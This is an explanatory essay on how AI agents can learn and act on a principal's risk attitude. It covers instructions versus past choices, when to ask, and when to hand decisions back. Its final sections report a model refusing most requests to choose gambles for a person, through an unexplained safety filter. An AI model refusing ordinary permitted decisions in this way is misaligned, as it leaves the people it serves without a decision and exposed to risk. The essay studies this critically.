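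Human advisers also have some freedom to act on their own attitudes. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that someone who will feel responsible for a bad outcome may choose more cautiously than the person affected would. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude belongs to the decision-maker, they should be free to choose more boldly as well. It is also unclear whose attitude an AI agent would be acting on. It could be the model's default, which perhaps nobody chose, or that of the developer, who may care most about avoiding lawsuits.

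### Learning the principal's attitude

An agent meant to follow its principal needs evidence of what the principal wants. Ellis and Huang compared two kinds of evidence, past choices and written instructions, and gave participants a financial reason to make both informative. At the end, they selected one of four sets of 13 choices at random and paid out one choice from it. One set was made by an agent that had seen the participant's past choices, one by an agent that had read their instructions, one by whichever of these two agents the participant had picked, and one by the participant.

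The agent with no information about the person matched 65% of people's new choices, compared with 71% for the agent with instructions and 74% for the agent with past choices. Knowing the individual therefore added less than ten percentage points. Two past choices did as well as the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or pairs modelled on the Allais paradox, but not if they came from easy pairs.

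The instructions people wrote themselves averaged 239 characters. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 write instructions based on each person's past choices, and these averaged 1,546 characters. An agent that followed Claude's instructions matched 73% of the new choices, about the same share as the agent that saw the past choices directly.

Instructions worked worst for people who often made Allais-type choices. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns per person. Each additional pattern went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain, because someone who follows expected utility theory only has to describe how much they value different amounts of money, while someone who follows prospect theory also has to describe how they weight probabilities.

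An expected utility model fitted to each person's 13 past choices matched 75% of their new ones, and cumulative prospect theory did about as well. Thirteen choices are few for estimating several parameters, so a longer test might favour prospect theory. A deployer who can ask a new customer only a few questions may do just as well with the simpler expected utility model.

People were poor judges of which agent served them better. The agent based on past choices worked better for 46% of participants and the one based on instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the better agent, which is not reliably better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. A short trial before people delegate real decisions could show them how often each agent matches their choices.

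An agent that uses both kinds of evidence has to decide what to do when they conflict. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A principal who switched models could therefore get different decisions from the same information.

Judging agents by these match rates also means taking a side in the ethical dispute, because an agent scores well when it chooses what the person would have chosen, including any mistakes. An agent that corrected those mistakes would score worse even if the person ended up better off. A person can write "don't copy my habit of holding on to losing shares" in their instructions, but their past choices show only the habit and not that they want to avoid it.

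### Asking, handing back and refusing

When an agent is unsure what its principal wants, it can also ask. Suppose an agent can take a sure $45 or a 50% chance of $100. It thinks its principal is equally likely to value the gamble at $50 or at $37. Taking the sure amount has a 50% chance of costing the principal $5, an average loss of $2.50. Gambling has a 50% chance of costing them $8, an average loss of $4. So asking is worthwhile if the interruption costs the principal less than $2.50.

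Prospect theory can supply the $50 and the $37, but not the agent's uncertainty about which applies or the burden of interrupting someone. A model fitted to the agent's choices between gambles therefore can't predict when the agent will ask its principal. Two agents with identical parameters could differ greatly in how often they ask.

The agent can also hand the whole decision back to the principal, as Robinhood's app does when it asks customers to approve a trade. The agent then doesn't have to estimate the principal's risk attitude, but the principal loses much of the benefit of delegating. The agent also still influences the decision, because it chooses which trades to propose and how to describe them.

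An agent that refuses may leave the principal with neither a decision nor a useful question. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose for a person in the token gamble, it refused 69% of the time. It refused every time when playing for itself and least often when choosing for another AI. It even refused up to a third of the questions about some gambles with no story.

Opus 5.5's frequent refusals are weak evidence of any attitude to risk, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe the model as extremely risk-averse partly because of them. Each question offered a sure amount, which a risk-averse agent could have taken instead of refusing. The refusals also depended on the wording of the questions, including the order of the options in one scenario, and they came from a safety filter that gave no reasons.

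A refusal can still expose the principal to risk. If an agent refuses to decide whether to sell a falling share, the principal keeps holding it. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser does not have to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency. But a client whose adviser declines at least knows they must decide for themselves or find someone else. An agent that refuses needs to tell its principal promptly that the decision is still open and what will happen if nobody makes it.
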